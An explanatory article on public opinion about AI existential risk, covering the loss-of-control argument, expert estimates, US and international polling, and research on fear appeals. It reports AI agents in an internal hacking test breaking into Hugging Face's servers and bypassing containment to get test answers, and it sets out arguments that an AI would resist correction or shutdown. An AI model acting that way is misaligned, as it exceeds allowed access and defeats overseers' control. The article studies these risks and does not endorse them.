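# Public understanding of AI risk, and the role of grief, urgency and hope

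## What is feared about AI, and the words for how people respond

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures in computing, raised early versions of this worry, and for decades it remained mostly a concern of specialists. Since 2023 it has become a regular subject of news and politics, alongside AI harms that people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, deception and damage to children.

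Among people who take the possibility seriously, some are frightened and some grieve. Others feel that time is short or put their hopes in a particular remedy, and many believe the warning but carry on as before. A reader can reach a view on which of these responses help a person think and act well while staying undecided about how large the risk is.

### The argument that AI could escape human control

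In its plainest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and they may succeed.
2. Developers do not write an AI system's aims into it line by line. They train it by rewarding results that look right, so it can end up with aims that nobody intended.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to correct a system that is more capable than the people overseeing it. A system with almost any aim would also have a reason to resist correction, because it cannot reach the aim once someone has switched it off.

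If all of this holds, people could permanently lose control of such a system. The second step has harmless precedents. In an old example that OpenAI (2026) retold in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets again and again, so it never finished the race.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published that February, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions: the systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be in a setting where they can do so. The third is largely a human choice, since someone has to put the system where it can do damage.

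*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises: (1) powerful, goal-pursuing AI becomes feasible; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) systems with the intended aims are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to release; (4) some of the flawed systems seek power over people; (5) the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and, in April 2021, estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all six are true.

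In a chain like this, small disagreements about the premises become large ones about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, for all six. At 60 per cent each, the result is below 5 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to disaster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes others, such as a gradual shift of economic, cultural and governmental influence to AI systems. At the far end of opinion, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a sufficiently smart AI will develop goals that conflict with ours and that humanity would lose the conflict outright.

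Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. Some experts expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the talk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported in November 2026 that he worries more about a few actors capturing AI and, with it, everyone's supply of information. Other critics think the warnings draw attention away from harms already under way and could lead to rules that suit the largest companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself end the species, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

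The experimental evidence is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of the properties that loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. They found some evidence for most of the properties, but the best-designed study on whether AI systems understand their own situation found evidence against it. The most common weakness was artificial test settings, which may not reflect real use. All the systems reviewed dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the judgment does not account for newer ones.

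Experts' estimates don't settle the question either, and they can be compared only if they refer to the same disaster. People in the field use "p(doom)" informally for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent, with the middle nine-tenths of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a probability of 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow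 and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

### How the claim reached the public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (2023), in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares came out on 16 September 2025, as announced in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its own AI agents (systems that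 carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, in The American Conservative, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right".

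The July incident is relevant to part of the argument. Without being asked to, the agents went to extreme lengths to get the answers to their test, and they bypassed the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. This was a small real-world case of unintended aims and failed containment, outside the artificial settings that Uuk and colleagues complained about. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". However, OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, and staff at both companies detected the activity and stopped it. The incident did not demonstrate a system beyond recovery. Amodei's argument that catastrophe could follow also depends on his forecast that a swarm of agents with the same faults and much greater ability could exist within 6 to 12 months.

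Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and observed that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concluded that the industry should not police itself. A speaker's commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims against other sources, but it does not make the three-step argument stronger or weaker.

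### Hearing, believing, worrying, ranking and acting

Commentators often write that the public "is concerned about AI". That phrase can mean at least five things, and each would need a different survey question.

| | A question that would measure it | A person who has got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of the risk | Have you read or heard that AI might cause human extinction? | Has seen the headlines and finds them silly |
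| Believing it | How likely do you think it is? | Thinks it quite possible and trusts others to deal with it |
| Worrying about it | How often does it trouble you? | Loses sleep now and then, but votes on rent and wages |
| Ranking it as important | Which issues matter most to you? | Puts AI near the top and has never told a legislator so |
| Acting on it | What have you done about it? | Has written to a legislator or joined a protest |

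Pollsters call the fourth row salience, the importance of an issue compared with other issues. Moving people from the fourth row to the fifth is called mobilisation. It depends partly on efficacy, people's belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out, alone or with others.

The rows are ordered for convenience, and people don't always move through them in that order. A legislator who puts the risk at 1 per cent may vote for safety rules as a kind of insurance, without being worried. Someone else may be sick with worry over a possibility she says is very unlikely.

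The 2023 statement shows how easily the rows are confused. Its text is a claim about how AI risk should rank as a priority, and expresses no probability or emotion. The preamble described such concerns as hard to voice and explained that the signatories wanted to open up discussion, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The press release then cited a poll on what Americans believe. A reader who took the signatures as proof that the heads of the AI companies expected extinction mistook a claim about priorities for a prediction.

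It is just as easy to read too much into attention. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity, his post drew 142 million views on X. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) offered that figure as a sign of how fast opinion was moving. Views measure exposure, the first row of the table, and may well include people like the average manager described in the same column, who uses AI mainly as a search engine and does not understand the hype.

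### What each emotion is about

Worry, in the third row, covers several states that differ in what they are about. Most philosophers hold that emotions have objects, as when a man is angry at a bank teller or a woman is relieved that there is milk in the fridge. In 1963 Anthony Kenny added the notion of a formal object, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the characteristic a thing must have for the emotion to relate to it at all. *Objects and Contents of Emotions*, on PhilPapers, gives danger as the formal object of fear. Identifying formal objects is also a rough way to tell the other responses to AI apart.

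Fear is about a possible harm that the person can usually name, while anxiety is about a harm whose nature, timing or likelihood is unclear. Bindu Sivasankaran Nair, a management consultant writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, noted that "AI anxiety" has no universally accepted definition and described it as a growing sense of unease and uncertainty. Here the term means persistent unease about what AI may do to one's work, worth, relationships or survival, and it is not a clinical diagnosis.

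Grief is about a loss, and when the loss is expected but has not yet happened, it is called anticipatory grief. Grief also tends to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts emotions that come and go, such as anger, with long-lived ones, such as grief. A poll taken the morning after an alarming headline could therefore record a lot of passing fear and miss grief that people have felt for a year.

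Urgency is about a chance to act that will not last. It can be a calm judgement or a feeling, and it can lead the same person to favour both speed and delay. Amodei writes that he feels urgency about the benefits of AI because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In the same essay, he argues for slower development so that safety work can catch up before AI systems reach critical levels of capability.

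Hope is about an outcome that a person wants and thinks possible but not certain. Despair is about the same outcome, which the person still wants but no longer treats as something to act for. It differs from indifference, in which the person does not want the outcome.

### One forecast, five responses

Suppose five friends agree that there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand will think all five have overestimated it. But the friends respond differently from one another, because each person's response also depends on something outside the forecast.

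Ruth is afraid. She has two small children, and she judges one chance in five to be far too high for a danger to them. She fears something particular, an AI-designed disease. If she felt uneasy but could not say what she expected to go wrong, "anxiety" would be the better word.

Tomas grieves. He had always assumed that he would grow old in a world he recognised. The forecast does not imply that he has lost that future, and by its odds he probably will not lose it to a catastrophe. His grief also comes from his attachment to that particular future. Some of it is anticipatory, and some is for the confidence he has already lost in making plans.

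Priya feels urgency because she adds a belief about timing to her forecast. A 20 per cent risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 2.2 per cent for each year that begins without a catastrophe, and that alone doesn't make any year more important than another. But Priya believes that an international agreement within two years would halve the ten-year risk, and that the same agreement in year six would achieve almost nothing. If she is wrong about that, her urgency is misplaced even though her forecast is sound.

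Owen is hopeful, in that he wants the outcome he gives an 80 per cent chance and thinks it is still possible. If he raised his forecast to 95 per cent because he felt hopeful, he would be changing it without evidence. He also thinks that enough people pressing for safety rules could improve the odds, which is a claim about efficacy that can be tested.

Lena despairs. She wants what Owen wants and accepts the same 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but she has stopped trying to reduce it because she believes nothing she could do, alone or with others, would make a difference. A better forecast might not help her much, since a 5 per cent risk can feel just as impossible to change. She would need a different kind of evidence, such as a case where people no more powerful than her changed what a government or company did.

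## What the public believes, how worried it is, and how much the issue matters to it

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and roughly a third see a high risk that it will end the human race. It is much less clear whether they rank it among their country's main problems. Pollsters ask about belief and worry far more often than about how much the issue matters to people, and small changes in a question can shift the results by tens of percentage points.

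### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for slower AI development. Seventeen per cent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

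The following month, Ipsos asked Americans about several possible consequences of the growth of AI in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Most of the gap between the Politico and Ipsos figures consists of people who chose "moderate" in the Politico poll. The top two answers in that poll come to 37 per cent, which is close to the Ipsos figure, so the gap does not show that belief halved in a few weeks. Respondents may also mean different things by "moderate", with one thinking of a 5 per cent chance and another of 40 per cent. Landymore's headline presents a moderate risk as terror, but judging a risk to be moderate is different from being terrified of it.

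A single survey question can give several figures for public concern about AI, depending on which answers count as "concerned". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 adults that the company ran between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Asked how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans", 21 per cent said extremely, 20 per cent very, 28 per cent somewhat and 25 per cent not at all. Counting only the extremely concerned gives 21 per cent, adding the very concerned gives 41 per cent, and adding the somewhat concerned gives 69 per cent.

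Two headlines seem to contradict each other. One was that 53 per cent of Americans think AI is likely to destroy humanity. The other, from March 2026, was *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). The 53 per cent comes from a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov (2025) ran for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October. It reflects how likely people think that outcome is, and with a margin of error of 3.1 points it is only just a majority. Hedrih described an online study of attitudes, in which most people leaned optimistic and disagreed with extremely negative views of AI.

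The same person could fit both headlines if she thinks AI will probably end badly one day, but finds it useful at work and disagrees that it is purely harmful. The study also found that lonelier and more neurotic people took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. Answers to attitude questions may therefore depend on temperament as well as on beliefs about what the technology will do.

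The verb in the question also affects the results. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers a survey about what AI "could eventually" do, conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. YouGov has asked how concerned people are about the possibility of extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction from a list. Results from such questions range from about one person in six to three in four.

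| What respondents were judging | Survey | Share who agreed or chose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Axios, July 2023, 1,001 people | About 75% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% |
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 adults | 53% |
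| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 33% |
| AI or robots are among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, 2023 | About 17% |

Time can't explain this spread, because the highest and lowest figures are both from 2023. Only the last question had respondents weigh AI against other dangers. In the August 2025 round, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. A person may think AI is quite dangerous and still consider three other threats worse.

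Public belief in the risk also coexists with doubts about the people who warn of it. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

Questions about extinction change from poll to poll, which makes trends hard to track. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is part of a more consistent series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned had risen from 37 per cent in November 2021.

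Nearly all of that rise happened within eight months. The figure was 38 per cent in December 2022 and 52 per cent at the start of August 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. But the change of wording does not explain the jump, because the December 2022 question already used the present wording and produced almost the same result as the old one.

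In between, ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and spread quickly, and in May 2023 leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed the joint statement on the risk of extinction. The series can't separate the effects of these two events. The question is about AI in daily life and does not mention extinction, so the answers don't distinguish a person who dislikes automated customer service from one who expects human extinction.

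It also measures the balance between two feelings but not their strength. On 12–15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how worried they were about AI. Its report, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that 63 per cent were extremely or very worried, 7 points more than two years earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The same half of the country may be worried now as in 2023, but more intensely.

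The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed mostly the same people twice, which makes change easier to detect. It asked whether AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years would be positive or negative. It surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 42 per cent expected a negative impact in the first wave and 39 per cent in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so the results are consistent with no change.

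That second wave ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Pew's June survey was earlier still, so any effect of the incident and the warnings that followed has to be looked for in the polls of September and October. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent called AI's current impact on society negative, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the margin on a difference between two such samples is nearer 4, so the rise could easily be noise.

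YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development without stopping it. In a Politico poll that same week, respondents chose between a pause and continued development, and 48 per cent preferred a pause while 31 per cent wanted to continue. People who wanted slower development without a pause could say so in the CBS News poll, but neither choice in the Politico poll matched their view.

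Similar headline figures can also mislead, as two surveys about the speed of AI show. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted on 17–23 February, in which 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

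The two majorities, 63 and 64 per cent, are weak evidence that opinion stood still. AP-NORC's three answers left almost nobody undecided, whereas Pew had more undecided respondents. If they are excluded, 75 per cent of Pew's remaining respondents said AI was moving too fast, against 65 per cent for AP-NORC. This doesn't prove that alarm has fallen since February, because nobody knows how the undecided would have answered if pressed.

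### Jobs and privacy worry more people than extinction does

When pollsters list extinction with other risks, more people pick the others. In the October ABC poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), many jobs disappearing (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent) than of extinction (33 per cent). YouGov found a similar gap when it asked about technology in general, with 84 per cent concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41 per cent about a technology ending the human race.

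These figures count how many people have each worry, but they do not measure how much each one matters to a person who has several. Someone who sees a high risk of both job loss and extinction may consider extinction far worse. Worrying about one also does not necessarily reduce worry about the other, since researchers at the University of Zurich found that people who had read warnings of catastrophe stayed alert to present harms.

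Respondents to the Annenberg surveys judged AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one (57 per cent to 16). Opinion was most negative on personal privacy and data security (6 to 69), followed by children's safety online (11 to 61) and jobs (12 to 58). Respondents rated seven of the areas in the spring wave and six in the summer wave, so small differences in rank mean little, but the optimism about medical research is much too large for timing to explain.

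Pessimism about jobs has clearly grown, unlike general concern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, and from 61 to 73 per cent among adults under 30. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent the following year.

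Fewer people worry about losing their own work to AI than about its effect on jobs across the country. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41 per cent of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. In Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 71 per cent of 4,446 adults were concerned in August 2025 about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently".

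Polls consistently find that people are more negative about AI's effects on society than about its effects on individuals. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults on 7–16 October 2025, 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7 per cent considered it that risky for the average American. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years and 31 per cent expected a negative impact on themselves, so at least 9 per cent expected AI to harm society without expecting it to harm them. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally.

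Experts are more hopeful than the public about most of AI's effects. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares the two groups using Pew surveys from 2024. In those surveys, 73 per cent of the AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 per cent. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, and many have a professional stake in the field.

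The public is gloomier than the experts, but it tends to expect slower progress. It did so on 71 per cent of the questions about future capabilities where the two groups' forecasts differed. People can foresee job losses and a threat to privacy without thinking that superintelligence is close.

### How AI ranks among other problems

AI ranked low among public problems in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of people in five countries. Such a ranking is the right kind of evidence about how much the issue matters to people, because it compares AI with their other concerns. Most other polls that seem to measure importance don't make this comparison.

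About 8 in 10 adults in the October AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers. Voters may give the same answer about hospitals, schools, borders and the price of food, so asking about each issue separately would not show whether they rank AI last.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press for the same story that his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and said people relate to it. He does not know where AI will end up and thinks he can do nothing to control it.

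AI seems to have become harder to ignore since the Seismic survey. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Data centres, the large computer facilities on which AI runs, have become an issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the Annenberg surveys, overall pessimism hardly changed between spring and summer, but opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. The change was about as large among people who answered both surveys, so a different mix of respondents does not explain it.

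A neighbour who objects to a data centre may be worried about noise or electricity bills rather than a loss of human control. Among Annenberg's respondents, 38 per cent expected AI to affect electricity bills for the worse. Attention to AI has not grown on every measure. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about it was 78 per cent in the spring and 76 per cent in the summer.

The link to party politics is also weak. When the Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to choose a candidate because of it, however strongly they feel. The evidence up to October 2026 points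 to a rise in attention and one increasingly heated local dispute, but it does not establish that AI has overtaken wages, rent or health care in people's priorities.

### Party, age, sex and use of AI

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that this difference had disappeared by June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited.

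In 2026 Democrats have looked more worried than Republicans on most measures, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans answered "too fast". In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

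Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and some of his supporters may have come to agree. But the comparison uses polls from different companies, and there is evidence against a simple partisan split. In the Politico poll, Harris voters and Trump voters were equally likely to think it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Republican demand for regulation also did not fall. In the Annenberg surveys, 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little in the spring, and 58 per cent in the summer.

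Results for small groups need particular caution. Annenberg's press release on the spring survey reported that 72 per cent of independents wanted more regulation. Its later tables, which count people who named no party as independents, give 61 per cent for the same weeks. That group contained only 162 people.

The age gap in concern about AI has narrowed. In 2021, 31 per cent of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited, compared with 43 per cent of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the figures were 55 and 59 per cent. Nearly all of the rise among the older group came by 2023, whereas concern among the younger group has risen by 16 points since 2024. On some questions, young adults are now the most pessimistic age group. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 per cent of those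 aged 65 and over.

There is less evidence on how men and women differ, but it suggests that women are more cautious about AI. Majorities of both favoured careful development in the Fox News poll, with a larger majority among women. Worry had also risen by 9 points among women over two years, slightly more than among voters as a whole.

People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. Familiarity may reassure people, but those who dislike AI also have a reason to avoid it, and a survey of this kind can't separate the two effects.

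Heavy users of AI were not generally enthusiastic about it. They were evenly divided about its impact on the country, with 29 per cent on each side, and were as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet concern has lately been growing fastest among the youngest adults.

### Why other countries are more hopeful

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Stanford's AI Index draws on a wider Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In that survey, 59 per cent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent agreed that such products make them nervous.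 Some people must have agreed with both, since the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous. People in most North American and European countries were less excited and more nervous. Opinion outside the West varies, however. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, while excitement rose by 2.

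Trust in government is one likely reason for the differences, since people who expect AI to be regulated competently have less reason to fear it. In the Ipsos survey, 81 per cent of people in Singapore and 76 per cent in Indonesia trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54 per cent, and the United States had the lowest share, at 31 per cent.

Expectations about work differ just as sharply. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds of respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs, while in Nigeria, India, Mexico and several other countries more than 60 per cent expected it to create more jobs than it destroys. Workers in many emerging economies also use AI more. A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that more than 80 per cent of employees in India, China and Nigeria used it regularly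 at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe.

None of this establishes a cause, and Japan doesn't fit the pattern well. Only 32 per cent of people there trust their government to regulate AI, almost as few as in the United States, yet most expect AI to create jobs. Online samples in poorer countries are also younger, more urban and better educated than the population, although the Melbourne team found that the differences between countries remained after it allowed for age and education. And a question about products and services doesn't measure views on extinction, since someone in Jakarta may be excited about a translation app and have no opinion on superintelligence.

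Wording affects these comparisons between countries less than it affects single figures. In spring 2025, 44 per cent of Americans told Pew they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 31 per cent in the Ipsos survey of the same season. The Ipsos figure is therefore an unreliable measure of how much Americans trust their government to regulate AI. It is still fair to use the Ipsos survey to rank the United States below Singapore, because people in both countries answered the same question and the gap was 50 points.

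### A ranking decided by one or two people

Gaps between countries can run to tens of points, but headlines often rest on much smaller ones. In Chapman University's April 2026 survey of American fears, which covered 1,221 adults, 51.9 per cent feared AI's effect on politics and 51.8 per cent feared that someone they love would become seriously ill. That 0.1-point difference is enough for a headline saying that Americans fear AI more than a loved one's illness.

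The standard error of a percentage measures how far the figure from a random sample typically differs from the figure for the whole population. It is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of respondents. Here it is √(0.519 × 0.481 / 1,221), or about 1.4 percentage points. Pollsters multiply that by 1.96 to get the usual 95 per cent margin of error, which is 2.8 points here. The true share who fear AI's effect on politics could plausibly lie between 49.1 and 54.7 per cent, and the range for illness is practically the same.

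Overlapping ranges are not quite enough to judge the difference between the two fears, because the same people answered both questions. The margin of error on that difference depends on how many people reported one fear but not the other. If the fears were unrelated, about 25 per cent of respondents would fear only AI's effect on politics and about 25 per cent only the illness, and the margin would be about 4 points. If four in five people gave the same answer to both questions, it would be about 2.5 points. The observed difference of 0.1 points is well within both margins.

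Of 1,221 respondents, 51.9 per cent is 634 people and 51.8 per cent is 632 or 633, so one or two respondents could have reversed the order by changing their minds. The real margin of error is probably wider than the sample size alone implies, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. Weighting raised the margin in Annenberg's summer survey from 2.7 points to 3.5. Chapman would have needed about 1.9 million respondents to detect a difference of 0.1 points, if the two fears were unrelated.

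A larger sample would not support the headline's broader claim either, because a person who is mildly afraid of fake campaign videos and one who lies awake over her mother's cancer each count once. A fear about politics also doesn't show that anyone expects extinction. The Chapman figures do show that the two fears are about equally common.

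## Fear: whether warnings of extinction move people or turn them away

Experiments suggest that warnings of extinction raise people's estimate of the danger. But when researchers compare different warnings about AI, people say they would be more likely to act on those about other harms, such as harms to jobs, children or the environment. Some campaigners go further and claim that talk of extinction makes the public stop paying attention, but there is little evidence for this.

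A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. The most frightening lecture worried students the most but changed their habits the least. By their own account, a net 8 per cent of the students who heard it took up the recommended habits, compared with 36 per cent for the mildest lecture. Many later studies found the opposite, and researchers have since tried to explain when fear helps.

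### How fear could lead to action

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992. In this model, people who encounter a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If they judge it trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the person who raised it.

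Suppose a council leaflet tells a homeowner that radon, a radioactive gas, may be collecting in her basement and could give her lung cancer. If it comes with a cheap test kit and the number of a builder who can fix the problem, she will probably do the test. If it only describes the cancer, she may decide the council is scaremongering. Witte's model implies that a more frightening version of the second leaflet would be even less likely to get her to test.

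Warnings of extinction describe the worst possible harm, one that threatens everyone, but they do much less to convince readers that they can help prevent it. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave its readers nothing to do, and people cannot protect themselves from superintelligence individually. Any remedy has to come through governments and companies, so readers need to believe both that pressure would work and that enough other people will join in. Under the model, someone like Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who thinks he can do nothing to control AI, is likely to turn away from a frightening message.

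In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen published a meta-analysis of about a hundred studies of fear appeals. They found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with a strong message about efficacy, and produced the most defensive reactions when paired with a weak one.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, from studies of fear appeals. The appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which puts the typical person who received one above about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had roughly twice the effect of those without one, though both kinds worked to some extent. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

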